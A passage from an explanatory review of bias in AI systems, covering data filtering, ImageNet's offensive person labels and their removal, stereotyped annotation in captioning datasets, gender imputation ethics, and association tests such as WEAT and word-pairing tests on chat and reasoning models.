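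The settings used to generate an image also affect bias. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) tested one version of Stable Diffusion on portraits of lawyers, changing only the number of steps it took to remove the noise. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. A simpler experiment used a model trained on handwritten digits that usually had a matching background colour. The same trained model weakened the link between digit and colour when it took few steps and strengthened it when it took many. An amplification figure therefore applies to a model at particular settings.

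### Language models and their text

The link between data and output looks weaker in recent language models. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the training data and copies of the model from each stage of training. They gave the 7-billion-parameter version an occupation and a level of education, asked for a story about the worker, and used another model to identify the worker's gender. Women became more common with each stage of post-training. By the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times what they were before post-training, enough to turn an even split into 76% women.

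The researchers then looked for the cause in the 2.1 million example exchanges used for the first stage of post-training. Words for women outnumbered words for men by only 7.7%, which they judged too small a difference to explain the change. For most of the 15 occupations tested, the examples described men more often, so a model that copied them would have shifted towards men.

Differences in the prompts may explain part of the jump at the first stage. The original model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a story to continue, while they gave the later versions a direct request. But the odds kept rising between the later stages, which all used the same prompts. The researchers didn't analyse the training data for those stages, so that data could still be the cause.

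In its stories, OLMo 3 also over-represented women relative to the US workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations, contrary to the usual account of under-representation. Characters were still more often female in some occupations than in others.

The first OLMo, an earlier model from the same family, behaved more as the usual account predicts. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched Dolma, the collection of text used to train it, for sentences that mention one of 220 occupations. In only 28 occupations did words for women outnumber words for men, and women's share was highest for "homemaker", at 84.8%. Women's shares in the model's output correlated with those in the data but were slightly lower overall. Later training brought women's share back up.

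Thaler and colleagues call the first change amplification, but they measured the average change in women's share rather than the distance from an even split. On their measure, a drop in female nurses, which weakens a stereotype, would count the same way as a drop in female engineers, which strengthens one.

### What filters take out

Developers usually filter web text before training a language model on it. Some filters use lists of banned words. Others use classifiers that look for toxic language, or for "quality", which usually means resemblance to a trusted source such as Wikipedia. A filter that removes more text about one group than another changes that group's share of the training data.

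*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One filter, a widely used list of sexual words, flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people (those who aren't transgender). It also flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women, compared with 47.3% for men. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

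The researchers calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The percentages therefore show which filter tends to flag sentences about each group, but not how likely the filters are to remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender person.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences for the study, and they would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the figure for typical flagged text could be lower.

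Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, directly measured what filters remove. They identified people named in Common Crawl, looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and ran seven filters on the text. The table combines their figures for people of Western and post-colonial origin.

| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share of what remains |
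|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 21.5% |
| List of sexual words | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Quality filter trained on Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Quality filter trained on OpenWebText | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

(OpenWebText is a collection of web pages that users of the forum Reddit recommended.)

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harmful content makes women's under-representation worse. That is correct for the word lists and toxicity classifiers, but the effect is tiny, about 0.3 points for the list of sexual words. The quality filters removed far more text and raised women's share. Either effect is small beside the starting point, where women are only about one in five of the people named. (Wikidata itself lists more men than women, which probably exaggerates that gap.)

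Counts of mentions also don't show what the removed text was about. The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of Western women whose most common occupation was pornographic actor. Removing such text lowers the number of women in the data but may also weaken a sexualised stereotype of them.

Filters seem to do more damage to some groups' writing. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public text collections for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Excluding one collection of purely educational pages, it appeared in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. Even these figures are probably too high, because native speakers who checked a sample of these documents found features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

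Much of what remained was unrepresentative. In C4, a filtered collection of web text, about 12% of these documents overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts containing features of the variety were probably not written by native speakers. Some were social media posts by companies imitating the style. A group's language can thus be scarce overall and concentrated in a few genres.

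The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the C4 texts reinforced stereotypes, but this figure is weak evidence because they agreed with each other no more often than would be expected by chance.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Most of them were less likely to remove transcripts of everyday speech than lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts exist online, so better filters alone would not solve the problem.

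Quality filters may matter more than toxicity filters here. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that how well a model predicted sentences containing the slang was related to the sentences' quality scores but not their toxicity scores. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. But in Deas and colleagues' test, two of the three filters that didn't favour white Americans' English used Wikipedia as a model of good writing.

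### Closed datasets and older models

All of these audits depend on public data, which the makers of most commercial models don't provide. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, described its filters for harmful text only in general terms. Because commercial datasets aren't public, Deas and colleagues included public imitations of them, but nobody outside the companies can check how close the imitations are.

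The best evidence that data skews carry over into models also comes from old systems, including Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 from 2022 and the first OLMo from early 2024. Newer image generators may use different data, captions and post-training, so the figure of 60 to 70% may not apply to them. OLMo 3 is the newest model in these studies, and simple counts explained its behaviour least well.

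## How categories and labelling practices build stereotypes in

Someone has to define the groups in a dataset before anyone can count them. The audit of LAION-400M used seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the two people who checked its labels often disagreed. Labelling a dataset by hand involves more such decisions. Someone fixes the categories and writes instructions, annotators judge the person in each picture by appearance, and the dataset's makers merge their answers. A stereotype can enter at each step, and a model trained on the merged answers has no way to distinguish it from an observed fact about the person pictured.

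### A dictionary becomes a list of people

ImageNet, which dates from 2009, contains about 14 million images in 21,841 categories and is arguably the most influential dataset in image recognition. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), some of whom helped make ImageNet, describe in *Towards Fairer Datasets* how it was built. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton University researchers started in the 1980s. WordNet's nouns included 2,832 kinds of person. For each noun, ImageNet's makers collected pictures from image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to click on every picture that matched. A picture entered the dataset once enough workers agreed that it matched.

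Labelling photographs with WordNet's nouns works well for "Burmese cat" but badly for "philanthropist", because nothing in a photograph shows whether someone gives money away. WordNet also lists insults, as a dictionary should, and ImageNet's makers used some of them to label photographs of real people. In 2009 they removed the entries that WordNet marked as offensive, but many other offensive entries had no such mark.

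The search engines also introduced stereotypes. A photograph rarely shows that someone is Bahamian, so a search for the word returns the most distinctive pictures, such as people in traditional costume. (In the representativeness model, human memory also favours distinctive examples.) Workers then had to say whether each picture showed a Bahamian, and Yang and colleagues report that annotators tend to answer yes to such questions. ImageNet's makers required more agreement among workers for difficult words, but this may have favoured pictures that matched a stereotype the workers shared.

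### What the critics found, and what ImageNet removed

The artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford made these labels widely known in September 2019. Their *Excavating AI* describes a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser", a woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although academic rank isn't visible in a person's face. The hierarchy was sometimes as insulting as the labels. It placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which came under "sensualist".

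Crawford and Paglen also built ImageNet Roulette, a website that labelled faces in photographs that visitors uploaded. According to Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019), some people got "woman" or "microeconomist", and many got racist labels. But they had trained the program only on ImageNet's person categories, which most developers never used. The popular 1,000-category version of ImageNet has only scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player as person categories. The website showed what a model could learn from the labels, but it did not show that many products had learned it.

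The ImageNet team had started its own review earlier and had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 person categories that were offensive or could cause offence if misapplied. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 of these were offensive in any context and 1,155 depended on context. The students' instructions put "Asian", "Christian" and "woman" in the second group. People who use these words for themselves may still object to a program guessing them.

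Crowdworkers then rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 words brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Yang and colleagues recommended keeping only words that averaged at least 4.

| Person categories | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Flagged as offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
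| Kept | 158 | 133,697 |

These figures imply the removal of 2,674 categories and 1,043,587 images, which matches the difference between the old and new versions of the dataset. (The announcement by ImageNet (2021) gives 2,702 categories, without explaining the difference.)

The second test is flawed because a word can bring an image to mind easily when people stereotype the group it describes. The researchers used "nurse" as one of 20 words to check the workers' reliability, with 5 as the correct answer. A worker who gave a low rating because they thought nurses could look like anyone would have lost marks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with "daughter", which scored 5.0 even though daughters have nothing visible in common except being female.

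Stereotypes survived the clean-up of ImageNet. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found that the remaining "rapper" category contained only Black men and that "model" consisted almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women. Another 25,593 images from the old version had stayed under a different label, including some that had moved from "cover girl" to "G-string".

Few developers seem to have adopted the cleaned version of ImageNet. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models from a large public library, all trained on the full ImageNet. Only one had used the cleaned version, although 20 were trained after its release. The survey doesn't cover commercial systems.

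Other datasets had copied the same word list. Bad categories can remain in these copies after the original is corrected, because nobody has to tell the people who copied it. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found racial slurs among the categories of Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures, and its curators withdrew it after press coverage of the findings. Tencent ML-Images, a dataset from the Chinese technology company Tencent, still had at least 315 of the categories flagged at ImageNet, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy".

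### Guesses in image descriptions

Many newer models learn from sentences instead of fixed categories, which gives annotators more room to guess. The makers of Flickr30K, a set of photographs described by crowdworkers, assumed that the descriptions contained only what was visible. van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, challenged this with examples of biased wording and unwarranted inferences. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found the same among Dutch and German speakers, who often called a woman with an infant its mother. One German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians.

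Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, measured some of the gender bias in COCO, where most images have captions from five people. When a person's gender wasn't visible, the caption writers often inferred it from the setting. They called a surfer or motorcyclist of unclear gender a man, and someone under a red umbrella a woman. Bhargava thought guesses of "man" were more common but couldn't count them, because that would have required someone to judge separately which pictures were unclear.

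In 615 training images that each showed one person, some captions described a man and others a woman. In 77 images, one caption writer described a man and the other four a woman. The reverse happened in 47, although the dataset contains many more pictures of men. If the majority was usually right, writers mistook women for men more often than men for women.

Writers also used neutral words such as "person" more often for men. Among images where at least four captions agreed on the gender and none contradicted it, one caption was neutral in 39% of the pictures of men and 31% of the pictures of women. This could be another case of markedness, but men may also have appeared more often in the distance or wearing helmets, which would make a neutral word the natural choice.

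A captioning program that Bhargava tested had picked up these habits. It described a woman on a bicycle as a man, and described men as wearing suits and ties when they weren't. About half of the training captions that mentioned both a man and a woman used the phrase "a man and a woman" or something close to it, compared with 89 of the 95 such captions the program wrote. It hardly ever described the two as doing different things.

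### How merging can strengthen a guess

COCO keeps all five captions, but most labelled datasets reduce several answers to one. Taking a majority vote among more annotators reduces random mistakes but amplifies any assumption that most of them share. Suppose a surfer's wetsuit hides any sign of gender, and each annotator has a 70% chance of guessing "man". A single annotator would label about 70 of 100 such surfers as men. Three annotators deciding by majority vote would label about 78 as men, and five would label about 84.

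Yang and colleagues accepted a gender, skin colour or age label once at least two workers, and at least half of those asked, had chosen it. Two workers were enough for 70.8% of the images. IBM's Diversity in Faces, a dataset of almost a million photographs, used three workers' guesses about each person's gender and age. The merged label doesn't record how unsure the workers were, so a model is trained as if an obscured surfer's gender were as certain as anyone else's.

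### Who disappears from the form

Some people are missing from a dataset because its categories don't include them. UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 face photographs, records gender as 0 for male or 1 for female. Both values are wrong for a non-binary person. A trans woman's label may be right or wrong, depending on how a stranger reads her face, hair and clothes, and she can't correct it. A classifier trained on these labels can only output male or female, so it can't identify anyone as non-binary in other datasets either.

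A gender field with only two values makes gender look simpler than it is. Corvi and colleagues count this as erasure, even if annotators never mistake a man for a woman.

The UTKFace dataset labels each person's race as White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". The list mixes colours, a continent and a country. Someone with a Black parent and an Asian parent gets only one label, and everyone outside the four named groups goes into "Others", though they may have nothing in common. Crawford and Paglen compare the scheme to racial classification in apartheid South Africa, where officials classified people partly by appearance and sometimes changed their minds.

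### Measuring bias with the same labels

Audits of stereotyping often rely on the same labels they are meant to check. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) compared a program's captions with human-written ones, which it treated as correct for one of its datasets. If a person and the program both called a woman with a baby its mother, the comparison would show no error. The paper notes that it can't detect stereotypes in the human captions.

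Most counts of men and women in generated images rely on automatic classifiers, which can infer gender partly from the background. Research on image datasets has found that background colours can help predict gender even after the person has been removed from the picture. If a classifier treats a hospital ward as a sign of a woman, an audit of generated nurses will overcount women and exaggerate the stereotype.

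In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) offer a careful defence of such audits. They call a prediction of gender illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and argue that every prediction does this to some degree. A prediction can misgender someone, reinforces the idea that a certain face or name belongs to a gender, and keeps a narrow set of categories in use. They use "imputation" to mean predicting missing labels only to describe a whole group or system. They consider this illegitimate too, but think it can still measure a real disparity.

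Dong and Wang's argument depends on the distinction between gender identity and perceived gender. A recruiter browsing photographs online reacts to candidates' appearance, so researchers can measure the recruiter's bias using gender labels guessed from the same photographs, perhaps better than with the candidates' own descriptions. For a study of wages, Dong and Wang reject guesses from photographs and prefer people's own answers.

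The writer Julia Serano distinguishes traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, from oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms, including trans and non-binary people. Imputed gender labels can measure traditional sexism, but they mostly miss oppositional sexism and contribute to it.

Generated images are the easiest case for imputing gender, because perceived gender is the only thing to measure. Counting the women among generated images of nurses still reinforces ideas about what a woman looks like, but it can't misgender a real person. Films are harder because the actors are real, and audiences judge gender from voices and dialogue as well as the faces a classifier analyses. Dong and Wang suggest that identifying the actors and consulting their biographies would probably be more accurate, though facial recognition also has ethical problems.

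They would allow imputation only when it brings a benefit that nothing else can. Researchers should predict how people perceive gender in one particular setting, and report totals instead of individual labels. To get those totals, they should add up the classifier's probabilities instead of labelling each person "man" or "woman" and counting the labels. Counting only the most likely label can skew totals, as it did when assigning each North Carolina voter their most likely race undercounted Black voters.

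Some critics reject even this. The researcher Os Keyes, whom Dong and Wang quote, thinks that no system for defining people's gender without their consent can include trans people. Another worry is that others will reuse the tools. One method of estimating race from surnames and addresses began as a way to study unequal health care, but advertisers could use it to target individuals. It is also unclear whose perception a classifier should imitate, since people in different cultures read names and clothes differently. Dong and Wang say that it should often imitate the perception of the person who might discriminate, but a generated picture may have millions of viewers.

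Refusing to impute labels also has drawbacks. In 2013, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used estimates of borrowers' race to look for discrimination in car loans. Opponents of the regulator attacked the estimates as statistically invalid, and a rule that imputed labels are always invalid would have helped them.

Dong and Wang's case seems persuasive for generated images, as long as nobody treats the results as a full account of gender bias. The word "illegitimate" is less useful because it covers both counting nurses in generated images and putting a scanner on a toilet door. Comparing benefits and harms is the main way to tell these uses apart.

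### Other ways to label people

The most obvious alternative is to ask people to describe themselves. The people in Casual Conversations, a dataset that Luccioni and Crawford recommend as a first step, agreed to take part, were paid, and gave their own age and gender. This respects their identity, but nobody can do it for hundreds of millions of images from the web.

Another option is to let annotators say they don't know. Yang and colleagues included an "unsure" label, partly for people whose appearance doesn't fit either gender. Annotators seldom used it except for a few categories, such as "birth" (58.2% of images), which showed newborn babies, and "scuba diver" (16.5%), which showed people in masks. The label prevents some bad guesses, but it combines people whose gender is hidden with people whose appearance is ambiguous. Dong and Wang discuss a film study whose "androgynous" label had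 a similar problem, since it covered both uncertain classifications and screens showing people of several genders.

Annotators can also describe what someone is doing instead of who they are. Yang and colleagues ask whether "person interacting with a basketball" would be better than "basketball player", and Luccioni and Crawford object to calling someone who hangs up laundry a "washerwoman". Describing actions requires less guesswork, but it also leaves auditors with fewer identity labels to count.

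Some researchers record skin tone instead of race. The Fitzpatrick scale, from dermatology, has six skin types based on how skin reacts to the sun. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) reports asking three workers to apply the scale to each of 28,315 people in COCO, and calls such labels "fundamentally imperfect". Yang and colleagues chose another dermatological measure, the individual typology angle, and merged its six groups into light, medium and dark. In an average ImageNet person category, only 6.2% of the labels were "dark".

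Workers can judge skin tone without guessing anyone's ancestry, but both studies used it as a stand-in for race, which it predicts poorly. In Yang and colleagues' sample of the "rapper" category, 66.4% of images had the label "dark", whereas Luccioni and Crawford saw only Black men in the category. Both could be right, because many Black people have medium-toned skin. If so, an audit that counted only dark skin would make the category look more varied than it is.

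## Association tests on language models

A language model can learn stereotypes from unlabelled training text because words for a group often appear near words for certain jobs and traits. Association tests measure these links. Researchers developed the tests for word embeddings, which many older language programs used to represent meaning, and later adapted them for chat models.

Programs such as word2vec and GloVe represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers (often 300) computed from the words that appear around it in a large body of text. Each embedding can be treated as an arrow in space. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

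### Doctors, nurses and the trouble with analogies

Subtracting one word's embedding from another's gives a rough description of how the words differ. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to..." by arithmetic. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied the same arithmetic to an embedding trained on Google News articles and got the analogy in their paper's title, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*

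They also searched for stereotypes more systematically, using a program to find pairs of fairly similar words whose difference ran parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". Ten US crowdworkers judged each of the 150 pairs it produced. At least half called 72 of the pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and 29 stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

Embeddings can also capture associations that simple counts miss because of markedness, the tendency to mention a trait mainly when it is unexpected. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", so counting these phrases would suggest that nurses are usually men. In the embedding, "nurse" was still closer to "female", because its position depends on everything that people write about nurses.

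The famous analogies are weaker evidence than they seem. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the usual code never returns a word from the question. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to...", it can't return "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. Without this restriction, the standard method returned "doctor" for that analogy and "computer programmer" for the one about programmers.

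But the unrestricted method also returned "king" when asked to complete "man is to king as woman is to". Its accuracy on a standard set of analogies with known answers fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because it repeated a word from the question. Neither "doctor" nor "nurse" is therefore good evidence of whether the embedding is biased.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' search for pairs doesn't require a starting word, but it can't pair "doctor" with itself either. It also used only the 50,000 most common words, which left out "gynecologist". With that limit, the search paired "doctor" as the male word with "midwife". When the limit was removed, it paired "doctor" with "gynecologist" instead.

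Researchers can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 paper in which Manzini and colleagues gave "warzone" as the completion of "Christian is to familial as Muslim is to...". On average, "warzone" ranked about 7,172nd among the possible answers. In an earlier version of the paper, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally asked their question about race backwards and still reported a stereotype as the result.

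### The Word Embedding Association Test

A better method compares whole sets of words chosen in advance. It is based on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys as fast as they can. Most people are faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than when "insect" does, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of a mental association.

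Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replaced speed with cosine similarity. (The journal *Science* published a later version in 2017.) Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, starts with two sets of attribute words, such as career words A and family words B. The score of a word w is

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

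where the first mean covers every word a in A and the second every word b in B. The test then compares two sets of target words, such as men's names X and women's names Y:

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

Here is an example with four names and invented similarities:

| Name | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
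| John | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Paul | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Amy | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Lisa | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |

The men's names average 0.08 and the women's −0.06. The standard deviation is 0.073, so the effect size is d = 0.14 / 0.073 = 1.92, close to the maximum of 2. A permutation test regroups the names in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than in the real grouping.

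The researchers tested eight names of each gender in an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. Men's names were associated more with careers, and women's names more with family (d = 1.81). White Americans' names were closer to pleasant words than Black Americans' names were (d = 1.41), and flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (d = 1.50). Some Black Americans' names were too rare in the text to test, so under-representation also limits what an audit can measure.

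People who took the careers-and-family test online had an effect size of 0.72, less than half the embedding's. The two figures can't be used to compare how biased people and the embedding were, because the first depends on how much people vary and the second on how much words vary.

A high d can also come from small differences. If every s in the table were a tenth of its size, d would still be 1.92. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that an effect size may be an artefact of how the words are distributed in the embedding. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a mathematical proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

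In a related test, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured how strongly a word embedding associated 50 occupations with women, and compared the results with women's share of US workers in each job. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The embedding had learned a good deal of accurate information about employment from text alone. But its scores aren't percentages, so the correlation can't show whether the embedding exaggerated the differences between jobs.

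### Why subtracting gender failed

If gender is a direction in an embedding, it seems possible to remove it. Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction g from ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he". They then changed the embedding of each word that should be neutral to

w' = w − (w · g)g

and rescaled it to its original length. The term w · g measures how far the word points along the gender direction, so w' has no gender component left. They also adjusted gendered pairs so that "babysit", for example, was equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather". By their own measure, this removed the bias without making the embedding less useful on standard tests.

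*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that subtracting the gender direction g leaves much of the gender grouping in place. "Nurse" becomes equally close to "he" and "she" but stays near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because those words have moved in the same way. A program can therefore still infer the removed association from a word's neighbours.

The researchers took the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words and had a program sort them into two clusters without giving it gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. They repeated both tests on an embedding whose makers had tried to confine gender to one number that users could delete. The table shows how often the results matched the words' original associations; guessing would match about 50% of the time.

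| Debiasing method | Clusters, before | Clusters, after | Classifier, before | Classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the gender direction | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Confine gender to one number | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

WEAT also still found significant associations between women's names and family or the arts, and between men's names and careers, maths or science.

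Some of this grouping may have little to do with stereotypes. The most strongly gendered words included "breastfeeding" and "training camp", which would probably fall into different clusters because of their subjects. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which are both associated with men but are similar because both concern mathematics. Still, a program that screens résumés could use the remaining pattern to favour men without seeing a word for gender, so it was not safe to treat the debiased embeddings as neutral.

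### Asking chat models to pair words

Many commercial chat models have private embeddings, and post-training changes what the models write. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested only the models' answers in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. GPT-4 had done well on earlier tests of bias. For example, when a question didn't give enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

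In the new test, a prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words and tells it to write one of two names or group labels after each. In one example, GPT-4 had to choose "girl" or "boy" for seven arts subjects and seven sciences. It gave five of the arts subjects to "girl" and five of the sciences to "boy", so the score is

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no overall preference, 1 a completely stereotyped list, and −1 the exact reverse.

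A study ran 33,600 prompts on eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found consistent bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The bias was strongest for race. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". The exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names, against which the models showed no negative bias. The models also linked gay people with positive words. Larger models tended to show more bias.

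The researchers also tested whether these pairings predict a model's choices. In one decision task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple called Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to suggest Julia for the wedding workshop.

More stereotyped word lists were associated with more stereotyped decisions. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by about 2.68. If a balanced list corresponded to a 50% chance of such a decision, a completely stereotyped one would correspond to a 73% chance. Scores from OpenAI's embeddings predicted GPT-4's decisions less well.

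The figure of 2.68 probably overstates how well the test would predict ordinary behaviour. GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word list was already in the context when it made the decision, and the decision may simply have been consistent with the list. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions also closely matched the content of the word lists.

GPT-4 was also less biased when asked about one person at a time. When asked whether a female student should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. The bias was much clearer when it had to assign one subject to a woman and the other to a man.

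### Models that reason first

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test with and without this reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes that showed consistent bias in the original study and tested each one 50 times per model and condition.

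| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but the changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant. The reduction for Anthropic's Claude is more convincing than the one for OpenAI because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas for OpenAI they compared GPT-4.1 with o3, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no built-in reasoning setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

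Apsel and Jones also tested words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral in themselves, but people often write about causing damage and restoring peace. The models linked words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning didn't significantly change this. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. The researchers suggest that it may bring in values the models learned during training, which cover race and gender but not words like "cause".

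A lower score could mean that the model is less prone to stereotyping, or only that it has detected a sensitive question. In the second case, it might still stereotype in a task that looks less like a test.

The human test measures speed, and the closest equivalent in a reasoning model may be how much it writes before answering. If a model wrote more before pairing "Julia" with "office" than with "wedding", the stereotyped pairing might be its default. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this idea, finding that reasoning models tend to write too much when their reasoning conflicts with an initial guess. But the extra text could also be a discussion of whether the question is offensive, so researchers would need to read the text as well as count its words.

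### Knowledge, disposition or artefact

An association test can't easily separate knowing a stereotype from tending to act on it. Someone who thinks that men and women are equally suited to office work could still guess which name the tester expects beside "wedding". The prompt has no correct answer and no option to decline, so the stereotype may be a language model's only clue to what the tester wants.

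In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT paired words with the names Sara and John. When it was then asked "could you be wrong?", it explained that it had read the request in terms of stereotypes. A model's account of its own answer isn't reliable evidence of how it produced the answer, but this explanation is plausible.

Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model to score 0, because such a model might not recognise a stereotype in someone else's writing. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) adapted the human test to measure selfishness and altruism in 24 models. It advises readers to treat its scores as associations between meanings, not as unconscious attitudes.

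Psychologists disagree about the human test for similar reasons. Its scores correlate only weakly with what people say they believe, and some researchers think it mainly reflects which ideas people have often encountered together. On that view, a high score reflects a person's surroundings as much as their own attitudes. This interpretation fits language models even better, because they learn mostly from text.

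To show that a model is disposed to stereotype, researchers need evidence from tasks other than association tests, and the results vary with the task. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, found that one model's stereotype score could differ by 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two tasks about the same groups. A word-pairing score alone is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat a job applicant.

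Some associations may not be about people, because "black" and "white" can mean colours in a list of single words. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that post-training made Llama 3 70B 52.2% less likely to interpret them as races when the context was ambiguous. The paper argues that this lets stereotypes through, because nothing triggers a correction when the model doesn't process the words as races.

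Another possibility is that the model's answers partly reflect what English speakers associate with colours. Two other results fit this. Bai and colleagues found less bias when they used African names instead of the word "black", and reasoning made almost no difference to the results of Apsel and Jones' skin-tone test, which used words such as "dark" and "light". A user could still find it insulting to see "black" beside "agony", whichever sense of "black" produced the pairing.

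In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". Associations with colour can't explain this result, because neither word has a common meaning unrelated to gender. The pairings may still reflect how often news and online arguments mention transgender people alongside crime, risk or conflict, rather than a disposition to treat transgender users worse.

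Word frequency can also affect the results, because the embedding for a rare name is learned from few examples and a handful of news stories could shift it. To reduce this risk, researchers can match the two sets of names for frequency and check that the result holds with different words. To show that the model is also disposed to act on an association, they would need to collect its word pairings and its decisions in separate conversations, so that it couldn't copy its own answer.

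## Controlled tests of what language models write and decide

Controlled tests resemble the way people use language models more closely than word pairing does. Researchers write a prompt, change only the group it names or implies, and compare the outputs. If a model consistently rates otherwise identical job applications lower when the applicant's name changes from Ben to Julia, the change of name caused the lower ratings.

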